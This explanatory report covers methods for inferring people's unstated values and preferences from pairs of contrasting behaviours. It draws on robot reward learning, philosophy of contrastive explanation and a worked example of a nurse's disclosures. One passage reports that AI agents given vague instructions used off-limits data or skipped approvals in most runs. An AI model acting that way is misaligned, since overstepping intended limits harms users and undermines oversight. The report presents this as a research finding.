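# Inferring Hidden Human Values from Contrasting Behaviors with Language Models

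## What the method tries to learn, and why instructions and examples are not enough

Inferring values from contrasting behaviors is a way to find out what a person cares about but has not said. It starts with two situations in which the same person acted differently and looks for the reason. Either the person or a language model can suggest an explanation. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can answer questions in ordinary words. If the explanation proves accurate, an AI system can use it when acting on the person's behalf.

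The method tries to learn a person's values. A value is a lasting priority that guides choices across many kinds of situation, such as honesty or protecting others. Often the method finds a preference instead, which is a tendency to favor some options or features within a particular task, such as keeping a robot away from electronics. The two are easy to confuse, and the robotics work that shows the method most clearly is about preferences.

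### What an instruction leaves out

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "throw away the can". The instruction specifies the object and, roughly, where it should end up. It leaves out that the robot should keep clear of the laptop on the floor, and that the can should go in the recycling bin if there is one. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) centers on this instruction and a cautious user who wanted the robot to avoid electronics but never said so.

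Before planning, many robot systems reduce what the camera picks up to a state abstraction, a simplified description that keeps only the features that seem relevant to the task. In the system that Peng and colleagues set out to improve, a language model picks those features from the instruction alone. Nothing in "throw away the can" indicates that a drill or a laptop is relevant. Once the model leaves them out, the robot cannot learn to steer around them, because it plans using only the features in the description.

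Newer and much more capable systems have the same problem. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 48 computer tasks, first with full instructions and then with parts of the instructions made vague or removed. When the instructions omitted the constraints, such as which data was off limits or which actions needed approval, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full instructions. But they kept to the intended constraints in only 4.7% of runs, down from 98.7%, and no run both finished the task and complied. Checking only whether the agents finished the work would not have revealed this drop. It is probably steeper than it would be in everyday work, because the researchers had put forbidden tools within the agents' reach.

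Writing better instructions helps only up to a point. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys reading tennis articles. That could mean an interest in the professional circuit or in improving one's own serve. Adding a few sample articles might still leave open whether the user would like tennis-themed satire. People don't fully know what they want, they struggle to put it into words, and they would have to foresee unusual cases.

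### Why demonstrations do not settle it

The other remedy is to show the robot what to do and let it infer what the person wants. The robot usually represents this as a reward function, a formula that scores behaviors. Recovering a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm of this kind assumes a model of how people choose, then uses it to infer the scores from what the person did.

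Many reward functions can fit the same demonstration. Suppose a person steers the robot to the bin around a drill that lies on the straight path. The straight path takes 6 steps and the detour takes 9. If the reward function subtracts 1 point per step and 10 points for passing close to an electrical device, the straight path scores −16 and the detour −9. The detour would score higher by the same 7 points if the 10-point penalty applied instead to hard objects, expensive objects, or anything on the floor, so the demonstration fits all four reward functions equally well.

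*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced the field, with the general point that the same behavior can fit more than one reward function, and gives three reasons for it. First, a reward function that gives every action the same score makes all behavior optimal, including whatever the person did. Second, rescaling the scores leaves the best behavior unchanged. Third, two reward functions that differ in substance can both favor the observed behavior. The first two reasons are close to technicalities. The drill is an example of the third, because the four functions agree about drills but disagree about a wooden block or a porcelain vase.

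Real people do not always take the best path, so practical systems assume a noisier chooser. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a standard model in which the probability of a path is proportional to *e* raised to the total reward along it:

P(path) ∝ e^R(path)

With the numbers above, and only those two paths available, the odds of the detour are e^7 to 1, or about 1,100 to 1. If every score were halved, the odds would fall to about 33 to 1. So under this model, enough data can determine the scale of the rewards. But it can't distinguish "avoid electrical devices" from "avoid hard objects", because both give identical odds however many times the person walks past the drill. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data, even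 with infinite data.

According to the same work, this often doesn't matter, because there is no need to choose among the surviving candidates if they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, a robot that only encounters drills can safely use any of the four. But people mostly want a machine to learn what they care about so that it acts well in situations where nobody has shown it what to do, and the candidates differ in those situations.

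Words and demonstrations work better together than alone, but both can be vague at once. Hwang and colleagues study a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. One demonstration might mean "stay close to the person", "avoid the laptop", both, or "move in curves". If the user adds only "Stay away", that instruction doesn't specify what to avoid.

### A change in behavior as a clue

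In another demonstration, the instruction is the same, but a shirt lies on the floor where the drill was, and the person takes the robot straight to the bin. A person who minded anything on the floor would have gone around the shirt too, so this demonstration rules out that reward function. It also rules out a general preference for roundabout routes. The person may still have avoided the drill because it is electrical, hard or expensive.

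The method is based on the idea that when a person's behavior changes between two situations and the instruction does not explain the change, something unstated probably does. A contrast pair is two situations in which the same person acted differently. A good pair rules out explanations that repeating one situation never could, no matter how many times it was repeated. Similarly, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work on reward learning in which combining behavior across several tasks reduced ambiguity about the reward.

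The drill and the shirt still differ in dozens of ways, and something has to pick out the differences worth considering. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would probably guess that the student wanted small classes or a focus on liberal arts, rather than a name that comes early in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of choice treats all of these reasons as equally plausible if they are among its inputs. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that language models judge which reasons are reasonable much as people do, at least when asked to explain a choice in text.

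The language model and the person who acted can therefore provide different information. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what people in general care about, so it can infer that a person who avoids a drill but not a shirt is probably wary around electronics. Its only information about this particular person is what the question contains. The person may have reasons that no outsider would think of. Peng and colleagues, who tried the approach in simulation and on a walking robot, use both sources. The model proposes several preferences with a probability for each, and the system asks the user if none stands out. They give the example of "pick up my favorite object", where general knowledge doesn't help. But people sometimes confabulate, sincerely giving a plausible reason that did not produce their behavior.

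### From preferences to values

"Avoid electronics" is useful to a robot, but it is not a value. It might come from a value, such as care for other people's property, or from a bad experience with a dropped phone. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, overlooks this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences.

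*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences cannot represent people's values, because a ranking of options loses most of what a word like "honesty" means to the people who use it. A ranking also leaves out the reasons for a choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The choices look the same whether they come from ambition or from social pressure, but only ambition tells you much about what the person cares about.

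Edelman and colleagues raise a further difficulty for contrast pairs. To find out whether someone has integrity, you would look at cases where telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise requires sacrifice. But you only know to look there if you already understand what integrity is. No neutral way of collecting choices will reveal values by itself, because whoever picks the comparisons already has some idea of what there is to find. Edelman and colleagues propose building that prior understanding into how AI systems represent values, but they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

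### The nurse and the two patients

The task changes when the goal is to learn a value. For example, a nurse tells one patient a grim prognosis plainly but softens an equally grim one for another. The patients differ in four observable ways.

| | Told plainly | Told softly | Reading it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | asked directly | did not ask | respect for the patient's wishes |
| Company | alone | daughter present | concern for the family |
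| Age | young | old | assumptions about age |
| Time | morning | end of a shift | fatigue |

The direct question looks like the best candidate. Malhotra, Kanesvaran and colleagues (2019), in *Oncologist‐patient‐caregiver decision‐making discussions in the context of advanced cancer*, analyzed 41 recorded consultations in Singapore and found that the odds of a more explicit prognosis were about 51 times higher when the patient or a caregiver had asked. The estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 6 to 410) and the speakers were doctors, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. Even so, it does not establish that the doctors were respecting the patient's wishes, because a direct question is also awkward to dodge.

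The daughter's request makes it harder to tell what the nurse values. *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China* (Ko, Shamsalizadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 373 nurses, and 71% said that families often or always ask them to keep bad news from the patient. Only 20% reported fully informing patients, while 44% reported fully informing families. A nurse who goes along with a daughter's request may care about the family or may be following local custom. Almost half of the nurses also often or always felt pressure to withhold information to avoid contradicting the doctors, so that pressure is another possible explanation, which the table doesn't include.

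Staff sometimes speak to older patients in a simplified, infantilizing way, and *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* traces this partly to negative stereotypes that the speaker may not be aware of. This habit is a poor guide to what those patients want. In the interviews for *Older patients’ attitudes towards and experiences of patient-physician end-of-life communication*, older people frequently preferred open and honest disclosure, though others chose not to know. In the Singapore recordings, patients aged 60 and over tended to get the more explicit prognosis, the reverse of what the nurse did.

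The time of day may also matter. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* collects many studies in which people decided differently, and often worse, later in the day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test on nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. Callers late in the day did get higher urgency ratings, but different people call at different hours. So the researchers compared nurses who had worked about six and a half hours with nurses who had just started, who took calls from the same pool during the same part of the afternoon. The evidence favored no difference. Rating a caller's urgency is not the same as breaking bad news, so tiredness remains a possible explanation for the nurse at the bedside, though a weaker one than it first appears.

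Fatigue, unlike respect or concern, is not a value. If the nurse used softer wording because of fatigue, the contrast tells us nothing about the nurse's priorities. An AI system that learned to "soften bad news late in the day" would be copying a lapse. An assumption about age is also a belief rather than a value, and possibly a false one, though it may work together with a real wish to protect the frail. We provably cannot separate what people value from errors in how they decide by looking at behavior alone, so we need outside knowledge.

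Any one of the four differences, or any combination of them, could have produced the change. That makes 15 possible explanations, and this one pair of patients is compatible with all of them. The procedure for narrowing them down has four steps.

1. Choose the two situations. They should differ in behavior and in as little else as possible, which the nurse's two patients plainly do not.
2. Put the question, to a language model or to the person who acted. A good answer names a difference-maker: a feature that differs between the situations and accounts for the change in behavior.
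3. Decide whether the answer names a value, or instead a preference, a belief, a habit, outside pressure or plain tiredness.
4. Test the value before a system acts on it, for example by predicting a held-out choice, one that the inference never used. If the nurse respects patients' wishes, an old patient who asks directly at the end of a shift, with a daughter in the room, should get a plain answer.

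## What a good answer to a contrastive question must do

A language model or a person will nearly always give a sensible-sounding reason when asked why someone acted differently in two situations, so it helps to decide beforehand what would make a reason correct. Philosophers of science have argued about this since around 1980, mostly using examples about theater tickets, footraces and syphilis. Much of what they found also applies to the nurse and the two patients.

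The same reason can be right for one comparison and wrong for another. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example of Adam, who was hungry enough to eat the first edible thing Eve handed him. His hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear. The fact (the behavior we want to explain) is the same in both questions, but the foil (the behavior we compare it with) is different.

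### What the question takes for granted

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and represents the question as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the thing that happened. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what kind of reason the asker wants. In the nurse example, P might be "the nurse told the young patient plainly", and X might contain telling plainly, telling softly and saying nothing.

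R is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. He can say that the milkman's clatter woke him if the asker wants the events that led up to it, but if the asker wants a motive, his answer is "No reason, really", because he got up out of habit and the clatter isn't a motive. A "why" question about the nurse needs the same care, because the asker may want whatever produced the behavior or only the nurse's motives.

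A contrastive question can also sound like an accusation. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, draws on social research in which explanations are replies to a reproach, and most acceptable replies are excuses or justifications. A nurse asked "Why did you soften it for her when you told him straight?" might offer a long shift as an excuse or respect for the patient as a justification. Either reply may differ from what produced the behavior.

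According to van Fraassen, a why-question presupposes that

- the topic is true,
- nothing else in the contrast class is true, and
- at least one reason of the requested sort is true.

People should reject the question instead of answering it if any of these contradicts what they already know. "Why did the nurse speak plainly rather than kindly?" has no good answer if the nurse did both. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) gives a similar case in which Adam meant to eat both the apple and the pear and started with the apple because it was nearer. A correct reply to "Why the apple rather than the pear?" begins by telling the asker that Adam meant to eat both.

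The requirement that a suitable reason exists causes the most trouble when the goal is to find values. The question "Which of the nurse's values explains the difference?" presupposes that one of them does. If the nurse was just tired, any value named in answer is wrong, however well it fits. The question is still fair to ask as long as nobody knows the nurse was tired, but whoever answers needs to be free to say that no value was involved.

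Van Fraassen also suggests some ways to compare answers, though less confidently and without a formula. One is to ask whether another answer makes this one irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Janet's sex might seem to explain why she was turned down, but it adds nothing to the explanation once we know she applied in history. Similarly, the patient's age might seem to explain the nurse's wording only because young patients ask more questions. If the nurse is equally plain with everyone who asks, age is irrelevant once we know the patient asked.

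### From causes to differences

Van Fraassen lets context determine what counts as relevant, while Lewis and Lipton look specifically for causes. Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and, further back, the birth of the driver's grandmother. Answering a contrastive question requires some rule for choosing among them.

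Lewis's rule is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses Lewis's own example. In 1979 Lewis visited Monash University in Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. He also wanted to see good friends, but he had good friends at both places, so this wish would have helped to cause either trip and does not explain the choice.

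Lipton objects with a case in which Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still satisfies Lewis's rule, since a trip to Oxford would have been caused by Oxford's invitation instead, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Lipton considers repairing the rule by excluding any *type* of cause that would also have led to the foil, but this excludes too much. If Lewis only travels where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the repaired rule excludes the good explanation in the original case, where only Monash invited him.

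Suppose both of the nurse's patients had asked directly. The young patient's question was a cause of the plain answer he got, and it would not have been a cause of a plain answer to the old patient. It therefore passes Lewis's test, but it can't explain why the nurse treated the two patients differently, because both of them asked directly.

Lipton's replacement, the Difference Condition, requires citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford sent none, and the young patient's question explains the plain wording only if the old patient didn't ask. Lipton models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that share every possible cause except one.

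The condition has gaps, most of which Lipton lists himself. He has no general definition of a "counterpart". For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. Real cases also nearly always differ in several causes, some pushing in the same direction and some against each other, and the condition doesn't cover that. It works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, which a contrast pair provides.

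On Lipton's view, we would ideally observe the same case with a different outcome, which here means the same young patient being told the news softly on the same morning. Nobody can observe that, so the other patient serves as a stand-in. The choice of stand-in matters because the comparison holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than last year, and it had no food reserves in either year, the answer will be the drought. If we ask why India had a famine rather than another country with a drought, the answer may be the missing reserves.

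### Two kinds of question, worked on the nurse

So far "rather than" has covered two comparisons, which Miller (2018) separates in *Contrastive Explanation*. An alternative question has the form "Why did you do P rather than Q?", where Q is something the person could have done in the same situation but did not. A two-situation question has the form "Why did you do P here but Q there?", where both behaviors happened.

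Miller defines the answers with structural causal models. A model M is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and a context u sets the starting conditions. Together they make up a situation, (M, u). With "⊨" for "makes true", the questions are:

Alternative: why (M, u) ⊨ P rather than Q?

Two-situation: why (M, u) ⊨ P but (M′, u′) ⊨ Q?

Roughly, a cause of an outcome is a smallest set of facts such that, if they had been different and other relevant facts had stayed as they were, the outcome would not have happened. When the same model applies to both situations, the answer to a two-situation question is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ that meets four conditions:

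1. X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the situation where P happened.
2. X = y is at least part of a cause of Q in the situation where Q happened.
3. The two halves have no fact in common.
4. X is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

Condition 3 formalizes Lipton's Difference Condition. For an alternative question, Q never happened, so condition 2 instead requires X = y to be part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that is possible under the model.

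To apply this to the nurse, suppose the nurse speaks plainly only when the patient asks directly *and* no relative is in the room. The young patient asked and was alone. Each of those facts is a cause of the plain wording, because changing either would have softened it. The old patient did not ask, and her daughter was there. Here the two facts cause the soft wording jointly, because changing only one of them would have left it soft. The definition gives two pairs:

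⟨asked, did not ask⟩ and ⟨no relative, daughter present⟩

Age and time of day also differ between the patients, but they have no effect under this rule, so they are not part of the answer.

Miller proves that if we have found all such pairs, swapping the features between the situations also swaps the behaviors. This suggests a way to check an explanation, which we should do in both directions. In the nurse example, the nurse would have softened the news for the young patient if the young patient had not asked. But if the old patient had asked, the nurse would still have spoken softly because of the daughter. Someone who checked only the first case would miss the daughter, who is half of the explanation.

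Miller assumes that the explainer already knows the causal model. Nobody knows it for a real nurse, and it is more or less what we are trying to find. So the definitions describe what a correct answer would be, but not how to get one.

### Can we contrast events that are independent?

Telling one patient plainly did not stop the nurse from telling the other plainly too. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to understand contrasts like this. Their standard example is the question of why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis.

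On one older account, which Lipton associates with Temple, we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then noting that it ruled out the foil. That fails here because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Lipton argues that it also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude. On the older account, anything that explained his beating Christie would also explain his beating Williams.

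Lipton sees nothing wrong with the question about Smith and Jones. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that is the difference. Gijsbers also accepts the question but thinks that it combines two explanations: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. What joins them is a single generalization that we apply twice, roughly that people with untreated syphilis get paresis and nobody else does. (In fact very few people with syphilis get it, which Gijsbers sets aside at first.)

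Under Gijsbers's version, "He asked and she didn't" explains the difference in the nurse example only if the same rule connects asking with plain speech for both patients.

Other critics deny that explanation is contrastive at all. Shan reviews the main arguments in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. Temple and Carroll hold that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?". In Lipton's best counterexample, which Gijsbers discusses at length, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theater at all. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers's answer, which seems convincing, is to imagine a person who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This person has the same preference, yet it would be bizarre to give it as the reason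 they saw *Jumpers*. The preference still explains why they saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, because the contrastive question lets us take for granted that they went to one of the two.

Ruben proposes that a contrastive explanation tells us why P happened and why P eclipsed Q. Shan rejects this because in the paresis case there was no eclipsing to explain. Shan finds Hitchcock's reading in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) more promising. On this reading, we explain why P happened given that either P or Q did. But it is doubtful whether an explanation with that assumption is still non-contrastive.

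Strevens raises another objection. If all explanations are contrastive, then a bare "Why P?" has to mean "Why P rather than not-P?", and Strevens argues that answering the second question requires more than answering the first. A defender can reply that the contrast need not be not-P. Shan finds this reply unsatisfactory because a chemist may want to know why a flame is green without comparing it to any other color. Shan concludes that neither side has made its case.

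Looking for a difference-maker requires only that some explanations are contrastive, not that all are. The dispute still matters in practice, because a contrastive question leaves out reasons that both cases share. Respect for patients' wishes may help explain both why the nurse spoke plainly to one patient and why the nurse spoke softly to the other, but it does not belong in an answer about the difference. So a contrastive question should probably not be the only one anyone asks.

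### When chance makes the difference

People are not perfectly consistent. A nurse who usually answers patients' questions plainly may one evening not do so, for no particular reason. A difference like that may not have an explanation.

Percival (1999) reports in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that Lewis thought we can answer a plain why-question about a chance event ("Why did E occur?") but not a contrastive one ("Why did E occur rather than E*?"). Hitchcock calls this kind of compromise untenable. He argues that if we can explain an outcome that might not have happened, we can also explain why it happened rather than something else.

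Sober (2020), in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, takes a position in between, arguing that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. Suppose a direct question raises the probability that the nurse will speak plainly, but speaking softly remains more probable. On Sober's view, the question then does not explain why the nurse spoke plainly rather than softly.

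If Lewis is right, the method can't explain any single difference in the behavior of someone whose choices are partly due to chance, which may be everyone. That would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Both sides could accept explaining a tendency instead of a single event. For example, something can explain why the nurse speaks plainly *more often* to patients who ask, even if nothing explains why the nurse spoke plainly on this one morning. *How chance explains*, by Hicks and Wilson, defends a related view, on which the setup of a chance process explains the outcome and the chances only mediate. In the nurse's case, the setup would include the patient's question. Explaining a tendency requires more than one pair of situations, because a tendency only shows up over repeated choices.

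Sometimes the right answer is that nothing made the difference, and Lewis counts this as information too. Someone who asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead learns from the answer "just coincidence" that there was no plot. Likewise, we learn from "no reason, it just came out that way" that we shouldn't attribute a value to the nurse based on these two patients.

### Why a steady value cannot be the difference

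Suppose the nurse does respect patients' wishes, and that this is why patients who ask get a plain answer. Under the Difference Condition, that respect can't explain the difference between the two patients, because the nurse had the same respect for both.

The formal version makes this clearer. Simplify the nurse's rule by leaving out the daughter, and add a variable for the value:

plain wording = (respects wishes) AND (patient asked)

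With the young patient, both conditions hold, and each is a cause of the plain wording. The value is a cause because a nurse who didn't care about patients' wishes would have spoken softly. But the nurse holds the same value with the old patient, so the pair ⟨respects wishes, respects wishes⟩ fails condition 3. The only pair left is ⟨asked, did not ask⟩.

A value that a person holds in both situations does not explain why they acted differently, just as oxygen does not explain why one barn burned and the one next door did not, even though the fire needed it. The more constant a value is, the more reliably the answer to a two-situation question will omit it, which is awkward for a method meant to find lasting priorities.

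Miller gives an example of this result from automated planning. A planning program has the same single goal in two situations but chooses different actions because different ones are available. The explanation cites only the available actions and leaves out the goal, even though the person asking doesn't know what it is. In a companion example, Miller asks an alternative question, why the program chose one action rather than another in a single situation. The answer there is that the program would have needed different goals to choose the other action.

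The nurse example works the same way. Under Miller's definition, the question "Why did you tell the young patient plainly rather than softly?" has two correct answers. One is that the patient asked, and the other is that the nurse respects patients' wishes, since without that respect the nurse would have chosen softer words.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) builds a similar filter into software agents that keep track of their own beliefs and desires. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen, although a colleague's card is available. When asked why it took its own card, it lists six factors, including its desire for kitchen coffee. When asked why it took its own card instead of the colleague's, it lists two: it had its own card, and it ranks using its own card higher. The second answer leaves out the desire for coffee because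 either card would have satisfied it. Winikoff calls the ranking a "valuing". It is closer to a preference than to a value as this report uses the term, but the example shows that naming an alternative in the question can bring out what an agent ranks higher.

The weakness of alternative questions is that someone has to make up the foil. Winikoff tested explanations on 104 people, who sometimes preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake and left out the fact that it was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have thought of tossing as a likely option. A comparison with something the nurse never considered could go wrong in a similar way.

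A question that compares two people needs a different kind of answer. Suppose two nurses see the same patient on the same morning, and one speaks plainly while the other softens the news. The patient's question can't explain the difference, because both nurses heard it. Miller's most general definition allows the two situations to have different models, so the answer can cite a difference in how each model turns the same facts into action. Miller has in mind a program before and after an update, but the definition also fits two people with different values, or one person whose values have changed, such as a nurse before and after a death in the family.

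| Question | Example | Can a value be the difference-maker? |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two situations | Why plain with the young patient but soft with the old one? | No, if the person's values stayed the same |
| One person, one situation, imagined alternative | Why plain with the young patient rather than soft? | Yes, and so can a feature of the situation |
| Two people, one situation | Why was this nurse plain when a colleague was not? | Yes, if the two differ in that value |

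A difference in how two people behave may not come from a difference in their values. Two nurses also differ in training, in what they think patients can bear, and in how much they worry about the doctors, and any of these could explain their different wording. Comparing them also hides the values they share. If both respect the patient's wishes but disagree about what the patient wants, the contrast will show the disagreement but not the respect.

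### From the feature to the value

A question about one person in two situations can still lead to a value, but it takes two inferences. We first infer which feature of the situation explains the contrast. For example, the nurse was plain with one patient and not the other because only the first one asked. We then infer the value by asking why being asked matters to this nurse. In Gijsbers's terms, the value supports the rule that covers both patients, so we have to find the rule first.

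The second inference is uncertain. The nurse might respect patients' wishes, hate lying, find it embarrassing to dodge a question, or be following a hospital policy, and we cannot tell which from these two patients alone.

One way forward is to ask a new question, such as "Why do you go by whether the patient asks, rather than telling everyone the same way?" This is an alternative question, so the answer can be a value. Another is to find a new contrast, such as a patient who has written on a form that she wants to know everything but says nothing at the bedside. A nurse who respects patients' wishes would tell her plainly, while one who merely finds direct questions hard to dodge would not.

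This also explains why one inference is mostly enough for the robotics work. If the difference that matters between the drill and the shirt is that the drill is electrical, the preference "keep away from electronics" is nearly a restatement of that difference. The reason behind the preference may not matter for carrying a can to the bin.

A language model makes a different kind of mistake if it skips the first inference and goes straight from the two patients to "the nurse values autonomy". Nobody can then tell which feature the claim rests on, or check it. To catch this, Gijsbers suggests checking that the answer contains a contrast that matches the one in the question. "Because he asked, rather than staying silent as she did" matches, but "Because the nurse respects patients' wishes, rather than not respecting them" doesn't, since no one in the story failed to respect them.

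### A checklist

Anyone judging an answer to a two-situation question about one person can ask:

1. Did both behaviors happen as the question describes them? If not, correct the question.
2. Is it clear what sort of reason the question asks for, and could the reply have been "no value was involved" or "no reason"?
3. Does the answer name a feature that was present in one situation and had no counterpart in the other?
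4. Would swapping that feature change the behavior, or at least make the change much more likely, in *both*, situations?
5. Does some other feature make this one irrelevant, as the department did with Janet's sex?
6. If the answer also names a value, what supports the step from the feature to that value rather than to a habit, a rule or another value?

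## Choosing two situations worth comparing

The checklist applies only after someone has picked the two situations, and many pairs can't support a good answer, no matter who gives it. A spurious foil is a comparison case that can't reveal a value, either because the two behaviors differed by chance or because too much else differed as well. A question such as "Why be direct with him but gentle with her?" reads the same whether or not the pair has one of these faults.

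### Is the difference real?

Suppose a nurse speaks plainly 70% of the time and softly the rest, in both mornings and evenings. If we observe one morning conversation and one evening conversation, the probability that the nurse is plain in the morning and soft in the evening is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of the reverse is also 0.21. So the two conversations differ 42% of the time, even though the time of day has no effect.

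In general, if the chance of plain speech is *p* in one situation and *q* in the other,

P(the two observations differ) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose someone collects 1,000 candidate pairs. In 200 of them the situation matters, and the chance of plain speech drops from 90% in one situation to 10% in the other. In the other 800 pairs, the chance is 70% in both situations.

| | Pairs | Chance of a difference | Contrasts observed |
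|---|---|---|---|
| True shift (90% to 10%) | 200 | 82% | 164 |
| No shift (70% in both) | 800 | 42% | 336 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Only 164 of the 500 contrasts have anything to explain. An explainer that names a reason for every contrast will be wrong at least two times in three, even if it explains those 164 correctly. In about 2 of the 164, the nurse happened to go against the usual pattern both times, so a real shift can appear reversed.

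Repetition helps a lot. Suppose we observe each situation ten times and count a contrast only if plain speech occurs at least five more times in one than in the other (say, eight out of ten against three). About 198 of the 200 true shifts pass this test, and only about 21 of the 800 others do, so roughly 90% of the contrasts that pass are real. If we require a gap of six, we keep 191 true shifts and about 5 false ones, so more than 97% are real.

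This requires 20 observations per pair instead of two. We can reduce that to six by observing each situation three times and accepting the pair only if the behavior occurs every time in one situation and never in the other. Of the pairs this rule accepts, 88% are real contrasts, but it rejects almost half of the true shifts. It makes sense when we have many candidate pairs and need only a few good ones.

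### How often people contradict themselves

The 70% and 20% in that example are made up, but several experiments have measured how often people change their answer to the same question.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the same six cases, in shuffled order, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, 82 participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time in uncontroversial cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time in controversial ones. Participants could take back a choice before it counted and did so in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental choices probably don't explain the changed answers.

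Someone who gives the usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers in two observations about 24% of the time. Other experiments suggest that people change their answers at similar rates when they find two options almost equally good. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who faced such a choice again picked the same option 70.8% of the time. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, they did so 76% of the time.

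So 42% is somewhat pessimistic. If we use 24% in the table instead, the 800 unaffected pairs produce 192 contrasts rather than 336, and 46% of all contrasts are real. Most contrasts would still be due to chance if true shifts were that rare.

The pairs of situations that could reveal the most about a person's values are also especially likely to get different answers by chance. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study and analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when a case contained more trade-offs between the patients. These are also the cases we most want to ask about, because trade-offs make values compete.

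Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people relied on fewer features as time went on. They might have been getting tired or have worked out what they thought, but the choices alone don't show which. These changes are a reason to observe both situations within a short period, before the person's priorities can shift much. The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients, and an experienced nurse may be more consistent.

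### How much else differs

Suppose that the contrast survives repetition. The nurse's two patients differed in four listed ways, which left 15 possible explanations. Now suppose that the ward's records turn up two more. The old patient's doctor had asked the staff to go gently, and the nurse had already known the young patient for a week. Any one of the six features could be responsible, or any combination of them:

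2⁶ − 1 = 63

Each feature we hold constant roughly halves the number, from 63 to 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. We can hold features constant in different ways.

A **natural pair** is two situations that happened without being arranged, like the nurse's two patients. It takes almost no effort to obtain and shows what the person really did, but the two situations usually differ in several features at once.

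A **matched pair** also consists of real situations, but someone has searched the records for two that are alike in everything except the feature of interest. Such pairs are rare. If patients vary on six unrelated yes-or-no features, with yes and no equally likely, two random patients differ in three of them on average. About 9% of pairs differ in exactly one feature, and about 1.6% (1 in 64) differ only in whether the patient asked. Twelve patients form 66 possible pairs, so a dozen records might yield one suitable match. But that match gives only one observation of each kind, and for ten patients of each kind we would need about 640 records.

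Matching is also limited to what someone wrote down. A chart gives the patient's age and the time of the conversation, but probably not whether the patient looked frightened.

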